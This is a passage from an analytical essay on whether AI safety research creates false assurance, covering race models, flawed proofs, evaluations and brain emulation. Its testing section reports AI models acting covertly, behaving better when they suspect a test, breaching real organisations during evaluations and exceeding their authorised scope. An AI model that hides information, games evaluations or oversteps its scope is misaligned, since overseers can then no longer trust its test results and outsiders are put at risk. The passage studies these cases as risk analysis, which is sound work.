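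*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) later found that deaths among people in cars fell by 5 to 9% under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The fall was smaller, and depended on the statistical method, under weaker laws that let police penalise an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason.

Evidence from Italy suggests otherwise. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) studied what happened after Italy introduced a penalty-points driving licence. Seat-belt offences fell by 68%, while other offences changed little or not at all. Road accidents fell by 10%, but they report a strong compensating effect in injuries, along with more dangerous speeding and drunk driving. The new licence changed the penalties for many offences at once, so it is harder to tell how much of this was due to belts. Together, the studies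 suggest that riskier driving offsets at most part of the safety gained from seat belts.

AI companies may take extra risks that offset more of their safety gains than drivers' risks do. Drivers who speed risk their own lives, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill don't work for the company that caused it. AI companies also face pressure to move faster than their competitors, which most drivers don't.

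### What models of AI races find

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

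Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. These are equal when:

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

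The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to teams with an enmity of 1 and gives the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 67% |

The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous their systems are, so the danger comes from the advantage of skimping on safety rather than from false assurance. That advantage is smaller when *μ* is large, because skill then matters more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches for which *μ* is large. But the model has no term for a discovery that makes every system safer, so it can't show what companies would do with one.

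Robert Trager and four co-authors designed a model to answer that question, and Modeling Cooperation, a research group, turned it into a web application. In the model, each company trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company keep the same performance at a lower risk. But a company that wants to beat its rivals may instead increase performance until the risk is as high as before, so a small breakthrough may have no effect on overall safety.

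A large breakthrough does help, because companies eventually reach a point where more performance isn't worth the cost. Companies that care little about safety may already be at that point, so even a small improvement makes them safer. This matches the threshold example, where the method always helped when the developer was reckless.

Trager's model can produce a net increase in risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the necessary assumptions "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give this possibility more weight in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper on races between states. In their model, safety investments sometimes increase the danger by encouraging a state to deploy a riskier version of a technology. Once the technology is safe enough, any further improvement reduces the danger, and that point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile.

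Under both models, big safety improvements help, but small ones may not. CORAL's best outcome, in which its theory exposes a fatal flaw, would be a big improvement. If a partial result makes existing systems only slightly safer, developers are more likely to trade the added safety for extra performance.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition drives these choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which paid more immediately and brought faster progress but exposed them to a private risk. Those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, and their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain this. The experiment is only weak evidence about how companies would behave, because players in a game have far less at stake.

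*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether companies could agree to slow down, using a model of two firms that can race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. Faster safety research makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. But if exceeding the safe level of capability becomes less dangerous, racing becomes more attractive, and when the danger is low enough, both firms race. In the model, the firms know the true danger. If false assurance led them to underestimate it, they might race in conditions where better-informed firms would hold back.

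Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a scenario in which three companies race through the last stages of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. A speed rule for all three companies would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. These numbers are assumptions, but they illustrate how safety research can substantially reduce the risk in a race while leaving most of it in place. Gan makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

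### Proofs that are wrong, or that prove the wrong thing

For a mathematical project like CORAL, false assurance would come most directly from a faulty proof. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography. Dai feared that a proof of an AI design's safety would turn out to be wrong, or to rely on the wrong formal definition of safety. He said this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to write such proofs. He thought proving an AI design safe would be even harder, and that researchers wouldn't have decades to improve their methods.

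MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives examples of both kinds of mistake. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. Mathematicians believe this is impractical but haven't proved it, so the guarantee depends on an assumption. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's proof was correct, but his definition of security didn't cover this attack.

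Attackers can also exploit details that a proof leaves out. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying its error messages. Other attacks recover secrets by measuring how much power a computer uses.

Sometimes the mathematics itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a proof of its security, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof of one theorem was only four pages long, but nobody had noticed the error in it.

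Such mistakes could produce the figures in the threshold example. Suppose half of the original 8% risk comes from failures that a proof covers and half from failures that its definition of safety omits. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, it removes 4 percentage points of risk. If there is an even chance that it is wrong or its assumptions don't hold, it removes only 2 points on average, which leaves 6%. A developer that remembers the omitted failures but treats the proof as certain will believe the risk is 4%, and one that takes "provably safe" literally will believe it is zero.

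Software that checks proofs line by line can reduce the chance of a mathematical error. If checking the proof and its assumptions left only a 10% chance of a mistake, the actual risk would be 4.4%, and a release would be within the developer's limit. But a proof checker can't verify that the definition of safety is right.

Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the problem. The definition might fail to express what the programmers want, or it might perfectly express a disastrous goal. In the second case, mathematicians could check every step of the proof without finding anything wrong.

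MIRI accepted that no system can be provably safe in the strongest sense, and its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". It valued proofs because they give more confidence than people could otherwise have, and it recommended using them alongside testing. For an AI that improves itself, it considered a proof necessary but not sufficient. This is a reasonable defence of the research, since a company that followed MIRI's advice would put the risk at 6% and wait, but it doesn't show that companies would follow the advice. MIRI noted that people sometimes market encryption algorithms as "provably secure", a phrase that can mislead non-experts.

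Cryptographers can usually recover from a bad proof, because other experts keep attacking published schemes and users can switch to a new one. The developers of a very powerful AI might not get a second attempt.

### Tests, incidents and a shelved release

Companies so far rely much more on tests than on proofs, and tests can mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from its users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. The training may therefore have achieved less than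 the scores suggest.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 8% chance that its system is dangerous. It runs a test that it believes catches half of all dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. By Bayes' theorem, a pass lowers the chance to 4.2%, so the developer releases the system. But if dangerous systems often recognise the test and it catches only one in five of them, the developer has overestimated the test, and the chance after a pass is actually 6.5%.

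Tests can also do damage directly. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April. The people running the evaluations presumably thought the tests posed no danger to outsiders. This is evidence that a careful company can trust its safeguards too much, but it concerns how companies test finished models and did not involve a mathematical theory of agents.

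Companies may also ignore what they learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, and finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work in the long term. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

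This change concerns company policy rather than research, and its effect on false assurance isn't obvious. A company that won't pause benefits less from a method that reveals danger. But false assurance also does less harm, because it doesn't change the decision of a company that would have released the system anyway. In the threshold example, the change moves a company towards the reckless row, where the method reduces the risk by 2 points.

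The clearest evidence of benefit came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. This resembles the last row of the table, in which a method reveals a danger and the developer waits. But it is only one case, and the tests may not have been the only reason for the decision. The Associated Press had reported days earlier that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, so the company already had reasons for caution.

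The shelved release also concerns testing rather than speculative research, but it bears on a step that matters to both. CORAL can avert a catastrophe only if a company changes its plans after learning of a flaw, and OpenAI appears to have done so at considerable cost. CORAL's donor might slightly raise her estimate of the chance that a company would do this. But OpenAI was responding to the behaviour of a model it had already built, and a theorem about a class of agents would be easier to dismiss.

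She has less evidence about whether a company would trust a proof too much, because no leading company has based a release on one. A proof would be much less likely to cause a bad release if companies kept all their existing tests and used it only as an additional check. CORAL could encourage this by publishing each proof with a list of its assumptions and a way to test each one, which would give a company's engineers more to check before a release.

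## Brain emulation as a case where help and harm are hard to separate

A donor to CORAL might be able to lower *h* without losing much of *b*, because the group can publish a theorem and hold back an algorithm. A donor to whole brain emulation is much less able to do this, because the knowledge researchers would need to copy a trustworthy person is largely the same knowledge that might help someone else build a dangerous AI.

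*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan for scanning a particular person's brain and building software that behaves in essentially the same way, and for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains the last requirement by contrasting an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

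### Scanning, interpreting and simulating

A human brain has 86 billion neurons joined by about 170 trillion synapses, the connections through which they signal each other. Researchers can scan a brain in two ways, both of which destroy it. They can preserve it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. They can also swell the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under a light microscope. This second method makes it easier to see which proteins are present.

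To interpret the scan, software traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Researchers also need rules for how each neuron responds to signals and how its connections change with experience. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, scientists understand the fast responses fairly well but not the slower changes behind learning. An emulation without those changes might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

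A computer then runs the model, supplies it with sights and sounds, and turns its signals into speech or movement. The memo's author estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour.

Nobody knows how much biological detail a brain emulation needs. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants chose a level between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two suspected that early versions might have to track protein complexes as well.

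Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, much as someone can copy out a book in a language she can't read. The researchers would need to know only the brain's parts, their connections and the local rules. This matters for safety because researchers who never learned how the brain works would have less to teach AI companies.

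### Why copied people might make AI safer

In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon gave several reasons to want emulations before AGI. A copied person would start with human values, which are hard to build into an AI. Emulations could also work fast. If the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. Researchers could test an emulation repeatedly, restart it from a saved copy, and keep it in a carefully limited role.

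The 2026 memo casts doubt on that speed. It estimates that early emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed, because thousands of chips have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. A four-year lead would then give each emulation at most about 20 years of subjective time. An hour of its work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

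An emulation also keeps human values only if the copy is accurate. Sleep loss, antidepressants and small genetic differences affect how people think and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start as a careful, kind person and gradually become someone else. According to the memo, it is quite possible that the emulation would be effectively drunk or insane.

In May 2023, thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether brain emulation could arrive in time to help make AGI safe. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives three conditions for this strategy: AGI must not be extremely close, a concentrated effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and doing so must not create other risks. Earlier discussions had reached no consensus on whether the neuroscience needed for emulation would bring AGI closer without making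 it safer.

### How partial knowledge could backfire

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the useful applications of partial results of brain emulation research. Anyone who fears that powerful AI will arrive too soon would count that application as a harm.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will learn to model some aspects of the brain long before they can model all of them. One group might build a very accurate model of a single neuron, and another might work out how a patch of cortex learns. Neither discovery would be enough to emulate a person, but an AI company might use either one to build a more capable system. According to the essay, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, but solving nearly all of it would be great.

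Suppose 99 programmes stall partway for each one that produces a faithful emulation. The research then helps on balance only if one success lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 99 times as much as one stalled programme raises it. Better researchers wouldn't necessarily improve the balance, since they would be more likely both to get partway and to finish.

Researchers could try to avoid the problem by copying the brain without understanding it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that copying the brain before understanding it may be safer for a different reason: there would be more emulations at the start, though they treat this as one of their weaker predictions. But Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that a project needs some understanding to know which data matter and to test its models.

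Pure copying is even harder with large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect scientists to map the wiring of ever larger brains but record the activity of only a small share of the cells, so researchers will have to infer what many neurons do. If they fill the gaps by training the model until it performs well, the result will be partly a copy of a human brain and partly ordinary machine learning. It might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then grow increasingly strange. AI companies would also learn from it how to turn brain data into a working system.

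A single secret project could keep its partial results private until it had a complete emulation. But it would need many specialists for many years, and some could change jobs and take what they knew with them. A more practical option is to map the brain's wiring without studying its learning rules. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that such work looks good from the standpoint of AI risk. The essay's author believes this "a little bit", but says they are not an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

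### What emulations might do once they exist

A complete emulation could also do harm. If one project can copy a skilled alignment researcher, another can copy a skilled designer of AI systems. Salamon expected emulated researchers to build AGI faster than ordinary ones. Restarting a copy would help a safety team test it, but could also let a dictator undo any change in its loyalties. Many copies of one person might also cooperate well enough to seize power.

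Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought much depended on computer security. Publishing the methods makes emulation safer if owners can protect their machines, but may make it more dangerous if thieves can easily steal computing power. They tentatively favoured open research. That advice addresses the dangers of emulation itself, but following it would also give AI companies every partial result.

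Even a peaceful world of emulations would probably not last, because someone would eventually build AGI. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that developing emulation first could therefore mean going through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose AGI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it came first. Suppose also that emulations, if they came first, would carry a 5% risk of their own, but their safety work would cut the later risk from AGI to 10%. The total risk would then be 5% plus 10% of the remaining 95%, or 14.5%, so emulation would help. If their work cut the later risk only to 16%, the total would be 20.2%, slightly more than the 20% without emulation.

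Salamon thought emulation probably improved humanity's chances. She was least sure whether anyone could make it come first, since better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI too.

### The state of the field in 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Much of their progress since 2008 has been in wiring diagrams, or connectomes. Researchers have reconstructed several complete connectomes of adult fruit flies and are correcting the first ones for larval zebrafish. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original connectome of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, to roughly $100 in the zebrafish projects.

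Scientists know much less about how these brains work. Nobody has recorded the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They have had the worm's wiring diagram for nearly four decades, yet the most advanced model of the whole animal reproduces only basic movement and can't learn. At the 2023 workshop, the bioengineer Barry Bentley said that when two of the worm's neurons are active together, a synapse connects them only about 1% of the time. Much of the signalling may therefore be missing from the diagram.

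At the same workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. Three years later, nobody has a connectome of a mouse brain, which is about 2,400 times smaller than a person's.

Flourish, a company that wants to use the brain to improve AI, has attracted far more money than emulation has. It reportedly raised $500 million (Deutscher, June 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one of Flourish's neuroscientists wants to collect data that would help discover the brain's "core algorithm". The 2026 memo puts annual funding for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars.

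### Adding up the routes

The memo predicts that AGI will arrive within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and that emulation will take longer. Even with AGI's help, the first human emulation would take at least another six months, and more likely over a year, because neurons take months to grow in the lab and researchers would want to test the method on mice first.

Emulations might still help if governments paused AI development after AGI arrived. Spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by about a third of a month. This matters only if the pause would otherwise have ended just before the emulations were ready, since a lasting pause would give them time anyway and a very short one would still end too soon. The memo puts the chance of that timing at about 0.3%, the chance of a world with a pause after AGI and useful emulations at 1%, and the resulting fall in risk at 10 percentage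 points. Multiplying these gives a *b* of 3 in a million.

The memo also estimates how much the same $100 million would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience supplies about 3% of AI progress and that the programme would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. This gives an average speed-up of 0.8 days, which the memo calls essentially negligible. But if losing a year of preparation adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier spillover calculations, 0.8 days adds about 22 in a million, which is seven times the benefit from the pause.

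The table adds the other routes and compares two situations. In the first, a close race, the programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making emulation arrive before AGI, and the risks are those from the first version of the two-transition example. In the second, AGI arrives well before emulation. Every figure is illustrative. The 3 and the 22 rely on the memo's guesses, and the rest are invented.

| Route (chances per million) | Close race | AGI arrives well before emulation |
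|---|---|---|
| *b*: emulations make the later arrival of AGI safer | 105 | 0 |
| *b*: emulations help during a pause | 0 | 3 |
| *b*: brain research helps align ordinary AI | 5 | 5 |
| *h*: partial knowledge brings AGI sooner | 22 | 22 |
| *h*: emulations cause a catastrophe themselves | 50 | 1 |
| Net (*b* − *h*) | +38 | −15 |
| Good share (*s*) | 60% | 26% |

With 8 billion lives at stake, the programme saves about 300,000 lives in expectation in a close race and loses 120,000 if AGI arrives well before emulation. Nearly all the benefit depends on finishing emulation before AGI, whereas partial results can speed up AI in either case. A donor would expect the programme to help on balance only if they put the chance of a close race above 28%. Among people who have studied the question, the memo's author knows of almost nobody who expects the two technologies to arrive at around the same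 time.

The third benefit in the table doesn't require a finished emulation. Research on how brains form values might suggest ways to train AI, and Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align. One group at the 2023 workshop won $1,000 to map how brain-computer interfaces could reduce the risk from AI. If the donor cares mainly about this benefit, she could fund such work directly instead of research that is useful mainly for copying whole brains.

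Listing the routes separately doesn't remove the complex cluelessness, but it shows which uncertainty matters most. The memo's low and high estimates of the speed-up are 0.2 days and 4 days. The next table varies only the speed-up.

| Average speed-up from partial knowledge | Net per million, close race | Net per million, AGI well before emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 days | +55 | +2 |
| 0.8 days | +38 | −15 |
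| 4 days | −50 | −103 |

Finding out how much partial knowledge of the brain speeds up AI is therefore most likely to change whether the programme's expected value is positive or negative. The programme helps at 0.2 days, even if AGI arrives well before emulation, but does harm at 4 days, even in a close race. The value of a year of preparation has the same effect on the calculation, but researchers have a better chance of measuring the speed-up.

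The historical record supports a low figure. The memo credits neuroscience with a strong influence on only two major advances in deep learning, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. Neuroscience contributed nothing meaningful to transformers or RLHF. The memo estimates that the most likely contribution from now on is zero, and its average is 3% only because it allows for a small chance of a much larger contribution.

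*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have been able to emulate. If that is right, the past is a poor guide to a programme that works, and the danger would grow as the programme came closer to success. The memo partly allows for this by considering a 20% chance per decade that brain research yields a missing insight worth five years of AI progress. That assumption would raise neuroscience's share of progress from 3% to 10%, which leads towards the 4-day estimate.

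Flourish may provide the first serious test. If its researchers recover a learning rule from animal brains and it clearly outperforms the methods AI companies already use, the donor should expect a larger speed-up from any similar discovery. If they fail, she can lower her estimate a little, though a company that can't find a rule in five years might still find one in ten. Success could also lower *h* for a later emulation programme, even though AI had become more dangerous, because once an AI company had the brain's most useful algorithms, the programme would have fewer left to leak.
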